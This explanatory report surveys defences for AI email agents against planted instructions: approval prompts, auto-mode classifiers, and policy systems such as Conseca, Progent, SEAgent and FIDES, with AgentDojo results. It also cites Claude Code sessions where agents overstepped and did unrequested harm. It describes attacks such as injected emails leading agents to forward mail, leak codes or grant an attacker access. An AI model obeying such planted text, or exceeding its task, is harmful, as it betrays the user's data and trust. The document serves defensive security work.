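The table estimates how long she would spend on prompts under three policies. It uses the median times from Hossain and colleagues' study, which were 16.3 seconds for a short prompt and 33.2 seconds for one arranged around the consequence.

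| Policy | Prompts a day | Time with short prompts | Time with fuller prompts | Actions that run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 60 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes | 0 |
| Approve all sends | 10 | 2.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 50 |
| Approve external sends and any send with a file | 5 | 1.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 55 |

With fuller prompts, approving everything would take about 138 hours over 250 working days, compared with 23 hours for approving all sends and 12 for the narrowest policy. The 138-hour figure is probably too high, because a request to search the inbox takes less reading than a request to email a contract. But none of the figures include the time Maya needs to resume what she was doing after each interruption.

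A user facing 60 approval prompts could get through them in two minutes by spending two seconds on each, but she wouldn't be reading them. Requiring approval for every action therefore either takes much of the user's time or gives her almost no protection.

More prompts could make the most dangerous request easier to miss. Suppose a planted message leads the agent to try to send a contract to a stranger. All three policies produce a prompt, but under the first it is one of 60, mostly about searches and labels. If Maya behaved like Anthropic's testers and treated the day as one session, she would have about a 5% chance of refusing the request near the end. Under the third policy, it would be one of only five prompts, all about messages that could do real harm.

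The narrower policies miss some harmful actions. If the agent put a fraud warning in the trash, only the first policy would trigger a prompt. The third would also let the agent email everyone's salaries to Maya's employees, if the figures were in the body of the email rather than an attachment. Maya could add prompts for deleting mail and for changing filters or forwarding. These might add only a few interruptions in a typical week, unless she asked the agent to clear out her inbox.

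### Should assistants ask less often?

According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, saying this creates friction without necessarily improving safety. Its coding experiment supports the argument, since testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

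In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't mention the Gmail connector, where sending needs approval by default. Anyone who relies on that approval should check that it still appears, for example by having Claude send a message to their own address.

The evidence for replacing people with an automated check is weaker outside coding. In Yan's study, people who reviewed each action blocked about 6 percentage points more of the unwanted ones than the automated reviewer did. That gap could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the large advantage that Anthropic found for automated review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. Anthropic warned that the classifier shouldn't replace careful human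 review where the stakes are high.

Prompts are worth keeping for sending email because a sent message is hard to undo and Maya has information the software lacks, such as which Daniel she meant. A prompt can also reveal an attack if it appears when she asked only for a summary, as an unexpected draft can.

This knowledge helps only if she uses it, and in the studies many people didn't. Fuller prompts helped, but they also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. In Hossain's experiment, participants who saw the fullest prompt refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, compared with 8.3% for those who saw the shortest. At those rates, Maya would wrongly stop about 1.4 of her ten daily messages instead of 0.8. The true number would probably be lower, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues also cite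 work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them more false confidence.

Supporters and critics of approval prompts mostly disagree about routine actions. Google, for instance, designed Gemini not to interrupt users during routine research, but routine emails are harder to identify. Replying "Yes, that works" is probably routine when it confirms a lunch date, but the same reply could commit the user to a contract.

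Some actions should always be blocked, so they don't need a prompt. Google's checks are designed to block spam and bulk messaging at the start of a task without asking the user. Maya could similarly choose Block in Claude's connector for any tool she never wants the agent to use. That would protect her even when she was too tired to read the prompts. But Yan's participants usually preferred to be asked, so an assistant's maker may have to choose safe defaults for users like them.

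## Can software enforce the limits without trusting the model?

Software outside the model can enforce many limits even after a planted message has fooled the model. Research systems that check each tool call against rules have cut the success rate of attacks on a common benchmark from about 40% to 1% or less. But these systems don't fully control what an allowed message says, and they struggle when the user wants the agent to follow instructions that arrive by email.

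### Why a fixed tier is too coarse

A tier applies the same rule to every use of a tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks. An agent asked to email Alice an update has to send a message, but if an agent asked to summarize unread mail sends a message to a third party, that message is probably a leak. A tier can't block the leak by forbidding sending without also blocking the update.

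Deletion has the same problem. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) note in *Contextual Agent Security* that whether an agent should delete an email depends on what it contains, what the user is trying to do and whether the account is for work or personal use. They tried two fixed policies on 20 tasks involving files and email. With a policy that refused every change, the agent completed none, because every task required it to write something. With a policy that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but the policy didn't stop it from forwarding mail when the task gave it no reason to.

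An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user. In the systems below, a program decides instead, using facts such as the current task, the recipient or the source of the data. Most of these systems sit between the model and its tools, so they add to the five places described earlier for enforcing limits. A narrow token is still useful behind them.

### AgentDojo, a common test

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. Its four settings are an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. The Workspace setting has an invented inbox, calendar and cloud drive, with 24 tools, 40 user tasks and six attacker goals. In one example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to email a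 security code to an outside address. Pairing every task with every goal gives 240 Workspace tests, out of 629 in the first version of the benchmark.

The benchmark scores results with fixed checks on what changed, such as whether the agent sent the email. This avoids using a second language model as a judge, which the attack might also fool. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

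Even a simple defence cut attack success to 7.5% with GPT-4o. Before reading any mail, the model chose the tools it needed for the task, and the software removed the rest. But the defence fails when the task's own tools are enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of the tests. It also fails when the tools needed depend on what the agent reads during the task.

AgentDojo has several limits as a test of email agents:

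- Six attacker goals are few, and nobody's real mail is involved.
- The tasks use at most about 7,000 tokens of data, far less than years of correspondence.
- Each task starts afresh, so the original tests can't detect a planted instruction that waits for a later request.
- Its original attacks are mostly generic. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add ones that adapt to a defence.

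Researchers still used AgentDojo in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at over 900. In Shi and colleagues' tests without added defences, the attack success rate was 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.9% for GPT-4o. Because models differ this much, the useful way to judge the rules is to compare the same model with and without them.

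### Rules written for the task at hand

#### Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian, both at Google, built Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. This model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any information the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, that information includes the user's email addresses and file names, but not the text of any email. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy. A planted message can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy, because the model that writes the policy doesn't receive the message.

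In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work email and answer anything urgent. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deletion, which the task doesn't require. Each rule comes with a short, readable explanation, and the developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts.

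On average, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. Part of the drop occurred because Conseca blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent then failed to find another way.

To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking that messages about urgent security problems be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked forwarding for every task except one, in which the user asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a demonstration with a single message, so it does not give an attack success rate.

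#### Progent

Conseca's policy stays fixed during a task, so it can't adapt to what the agent learns. Progent can change its policy, but it treats new permissions differently from new restrictions.

A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as allowing a Slack message only if it goes to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a change after a tool returns new information. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions includes another, then compares the two policies. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, a person has to approve it, or a setting chosen in advance decides.

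Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, so Progent needs approval to add the tools for reading mail and posting messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts posting to that name without asking for approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to send the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if the policy-writing model follows it and proposes to allow sending email, the solver identifies the proposal as a new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

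On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about the same share of tasks. The first policy, with no later changes, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%.

The 1.0% figure comes from a setting in which Progent approved every new permission automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's check prevents nothing there, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4o rarely proposed bad rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval, but the reviewers had to recognise the bad ones, which many participants in the studies of approval prompts failed to do.

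Users can add Progent to an existing agent by routing its connections through a separate program. This program can't check tools built into the agent, so an agent with its own command line could bypass it.

### Permissions on the data instead of the tools

Progent's rules apply to individual tools. If an agent can reach the same calendar through an API (an interface for software) and through a web page, the developer needs a separate rule for each. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. It arranges data in a hierarchy, such as a year, its months and their days. Each permission combines a place in that hierarchy with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026.

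Before an API call runs, a function supplied by the calendar's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted all of them. Before the agent sees a web page, AC4A covers the parts the agent isn't allowed to use.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with a simple game and a flight booking, but not with a mailbox. In the booking example, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read the calendar for July or add an event in June. It needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read a credit card. Sharma and Grossman do not report an attack success rate or the share of tasks completed.

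A mail provider could arrange a mailbox by label and conversation in the same way. Maya could then let an agent read one client's messages without letting it open a medical letter. The agent couldn't open the letter through webmail either, as long as someone had described the page correctly for AC4A.

That description is the weak point. The user grants the permissions, but an application's developer has to define the hierarchy and say what each API call needs. Outsiders can write the description of a web page, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook's calendar, but a redesign can make it outdated. By default, AC4A leaves visible any part of a page that the description doesn't mention, so a new panel could expose recent messages.

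Permissions also remain until someone removes them. If Maya lets an agent change the calendar on one date to move a meeting, the agent could later delete another meeting on that date. AC4A can use a language model to infer missing permissions and, in a mode called YOLO, grant them automatically. Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode isn't secure.

### Attributes on each tool

Under mandatory access control, a system's rules apply to every user, and individual programs can't waive them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent.

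SEAgent gives each tool five attributes:

- what it acts on: local data, something external or a physical device
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results come from a trusted source
- whether those results are personal

As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between the user, the agent and its tools. Each rule describes a path through the graph and sets whether the software allows the next step, asks the user or refuses.

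Two of the rules matter most for email. One blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions if the agent has read unfiltered external text. The other blocks the agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Neither rule requires detecting an attack, because each depends only on which tools the agent has used and in what order.

Developers or service providers are supposed to assign the attributes. For the tests, Ji and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and had a language model propose the attributes, which people then corrected. Attack success fell from 39.1% to zero on AgentDojo and from 26.5% to zero in the Workspace setting.

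Ji and colleagues tested ordinary tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank. In one version, SEAgent made the correct tool calls 74.7% of the time on tasks with one tool, compared with 70.3% for an unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, it scored 71.3%, below the unprotected agent's 79.3%. It wrongly stopped only two tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia.

These results don't show how many of AgentDojo's email tasks the agent could still complete under the rules that stopped every attack. That matters because answering a stranger's email means reading unfiltered text and then sending a message. The rule would block the reply if a developer labels the inbox as unfiltered and sending as moderately sensitive. Labeling the inbox as trusted would allow replies but remove the rule's protection against planted messages.

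When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user, the prompt shows the path that triggered it and lets the user refuse, allow the action once, or always allow that pattern.

SEAgent also deals with instructions that take effect during a later request. It clears the agent's context after each request and brings back only the earlier items that seem relevant, along with a record of where they came from. But it assumes the tools are trustworthy, so it wouldn't have caught the package that secretly copied outgoing mail.

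### Labels that follow the data

SEAgent labels tools, so it treats every message that a mail-reading tool returns the same way. Provenance labels are more precise because software attaches them to individual pieces of data. Each label records where the data came from and who may receive it, and stays with the data as the agent uses it.

#### CaMeL

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two of the best-known systems of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES, use a pattern that Willison described in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the work, and a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text.

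Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers published CaMeL in 2025. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and applies rules about what the program may do with them. An attacker's email can't add a step, because CaMeL fixes the steps before anything reads the email.

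An attacker's text might still change a value that a step uses. Ji and colleagues tested this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the house, using an ID in a recent message. Text added to the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A rule that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the daughter's real ID, which came from the same message.

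Tsai and Bagdasarian say that CaMeL relies on predefined rules. Shi and colleagues say that it also requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces how much work the agent can do.

#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it.

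When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. The result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the whole. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one email, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then a text based on both has the readers

{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

FIDES can then apply two rules before it calls a tool. An action with consequences, such as sending email, may run only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With only the second rule, a planted email could make the agent send a message, but not to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

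A simple agent with these labels would soon be unable to do much, because everything it decided after reading a single email from a stranger would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planner can use without reading. For example, the planner can tell a tool to send a variable's contents. If a task requires reading the contents, FIDES passes them to a separate model that has no tools and stores that model's answer in another variable.

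Suppose Maya asks the agent to summarise her three latest emails and send her the summary on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into one variable, has the separate model write a summary into another, and sends that summary to Maya. Only her request determines whether the summary is sent and who receives it, although the summary is untrusted.

A developer can also restrict the separate model's answer to a fixed type. A rule might let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer, which carries only one bit of information, but withhold a free-text answer, which could contain a new instruction.

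With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched the rules off, attacks succeeded again, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The extra machinery reduced completion by 6.3% when the rules were off.

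Someone has to label the data sources and write the rules. An agent's actions can also reveal a private fact that the agent never copies. If Maya's agent confirmed an appointment only when a medical letter gave a certain result, the person waiting for the confirmation could infer the result. Costa and colleagues don't guarantee against such leaks, because preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

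### How the results compare

The table shows what researchers have measured for each system. A dash means that the sources above give no figure.

| System | Who sets the rules | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A language model, for each task | — | 12.0 of 20, against 14.0 without it |
| Progent | A language model, for each task; people can add fixed rules | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | About the same as without it |
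| AC4A | Developers describe the data; users grant access | — | — |
| SEAgent | Developers label tools and write rules | 39.1% to 0% on AgentDojo | On API-Bank, 68% to 75% of tool calls correct, against 63% to 79% without it |
| CaMeL | People define rules in advance | — | Fewer than without it, by Shi and colleagues' account |
| FIDES | Developers label data and write rules | 0% on AgentDojo with suitable rules | 8% to 16% more than a basic planner |

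The figures don't show which system is best, because the tests used different models, tasks and ways of counting success. The zeros also depend on rules and labels that the researchers prepared carefully, so a small company setting up its own mail agent might do worse.

### One request for bank details, step by step

Suppose Maya asks her agent to summarise this morning's mail and to answer Priya, a client who wants to know when her order will arrive. Another new message, which claims to come from the accounts department at Priya's company, asks for Maya's bank details to be sent to an address she has never used. Her mailbox also contains a supplier's dispatch note, which gives the delivery date, and an old invoice with her bank details.

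The agent in this example uses labels like those in FIDES, along with SEAgent's option to ask the user. The software labels each piece of data before the agent starts.

| Data | May it decide what the agent does? | Who may receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Priya's address, from Maya's contacts | Yes | Maya, Priya |
| Priya's question | No | Maya, Priya |
| The message with the new address | No | Maya, its sender |
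| The supplier's dispatch note | No | Maya, the supplier |
| The old invoice, which Maya wrote | Yes | Maya, the customer she sent it to |

The developer has set two rules for sending:

1. Refuse unless both the decision to send and the recipient's address come from trusted data.
2. If a recipient isn't allowed to read everything the message is based on, ask Maya.

The software then makes three decisions.

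**The software allows the summary.** A model without tools reads the morning's mail and writes a few sentences. These go only to Maya, the only person allowed to read all of the messages. The software shows the summary as plain text, without images or links.

**The software asks Maya to approve the reply to Priya.** The reply passes the first rule because Maya requested it and the address comes from her contacts. The separate model finds the delivery date in the dispatch note and may return only a date, which the software puts into a fixed sentence. The second rule still requires Maya's approval, because the supplier sent the note to her and not to Priya. Maya sees the sentence, Priya's full address and the source of the date, and she approves because she wants Priya to know the date. If the agent had attached the whole note, the same prompt might have stopped her from revealing what she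 pays the supplier.

**It refuses to send the bank details.** The planner shouldn't propose this, because it never reads the message that asks for them. If a programming error let that text reach the planner, the planner might try to send the invoice to the new address. The software would then refuse under the first rule, because the address came from an untrusted message. With only the second rule, it would ask Maya, because the new address isn't among the invoice's permitted readers. Refusing is safer than asking here, since she might approve a request that appears to come from a client.

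If Priya's company has a new accounts address, Maya can confirm it with Priya by phone and add it to her contacts, much as she did in the release check for a contract. The address will then be trusted the next time Maya asks the agent to send the details there.

Other systems would probably handle this case differently. Conseca or Progent could derive from Maya's request a rule that allows email only to Priya. That rule would block email to the new address and let the reply go out without a prompt, but it might not stop the reply from including the supplier's price. With AC4A, Maya could limit the agent to this morning's mail, which would keep it from fetching the old invoice but also from fetching an older dispatch note. SEAgent's rule on sensitive personal data would block both messages if the developer had put her whole mailbox in that category.

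### Objections

#### The policy can be wrong

A program can enforce a bad rule perfectly. The policy in Alice's example requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block a reply headed "Re: Server down." A rule that allows too much is more dangerous, because it makes a leak look authorised.

Conseca also judges each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a misled planner could propose a series of steps that each seem harmless but together achieve the attacker's goal. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the problem, noting that sending one email may be fine but flooding someone's inbox is not.

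Defenders of written rules can answer that a rule, unlike a model's judgement, can be inspected and tested on past mail, and produces the same result every time. An organisation can also set fixed rules that take priority, as Progent allows, so that a mistake in one task's policy can't permit something the organisation has banned. To address harm that builds up over several steps, SEAgent checks the path that led to an action, and Costa and colleagues say their system could check the whole sequence.

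These answers work better for a company with a security team than for Maya. She probably won't read a page of conditions before asking for a summary, and writing rules in advance didn't protect people well in Yan's study. The assistant's maker could write the fixed rules for her but wouldn't know which clients she trusts.

#### Harmful text can pass inside an allowed message

Limiting an agent's tools and recipients doesn't prevent it from relying on false messages. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks that affect only an agent's text. In Maya's case, the summary could repeat the false request for bank details, and she might send them herself. If someone had tampered with the dispatch note, the reply to Priya could contain the wrong date.

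The usual response is to limit what untrusted text can affect. If the separate model can return only a date, a planted instruction can change the date but can't add a new account number to the reply. The agent can also show the source next to each claim, so Maya sees that the request for bank details came from an unknown address.

This works for dates, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. It works poorly for summaries and for replies to complicated questions, which require free text. Software can label such text as untrusted, but a person still has to check it.

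#### Many tasks depend on instructions that arrive by mail

An accountant may email Maya a list of documents to send, and a client may ask her to move a meeting. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email can't do either task. But when the user in Conseca's test asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, the policy allowed forwarding, the action requested in the planted message.

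Conseca can't tailor its policy to such an email, because the model that writes the policy isn't given the email. Progent can add permissions after the agent has read the email, but genuine and planted requests both arrive as text, so a person may have to tell them apart. FIDES can keep the email away from the planner, but if the next step depends on the email, the planner needs some information from it.

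AgentDojo may understate this difficulty, although it includes some tasks of this kind. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn puts more emphasis on helpful instructions from third parties and on longer tasks whose plans change. A defence that refuses every outside instruction should do worse on AgentDyn.

Maya could give particular people limited authority. She might let her accountant request tax documents and clients propose meeting times, but let nobody request a payment by email. FIDES has a form of label that could support this by listing everyone who may have written a piece of data. When the agent combines two texts, it also combines their lists of writers. If her accountant forwarded a stranger's message, the stranger would stay on the list, and the agent could ask Maya before acting on the message.

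The software would also have to verify that the accountant sent the email. Maya could limit the damage from a mistake by having the agent send tax documents only to the accountant's address in her contacts, but that wouldn't help if a thief controlled the accountant's mailbox.
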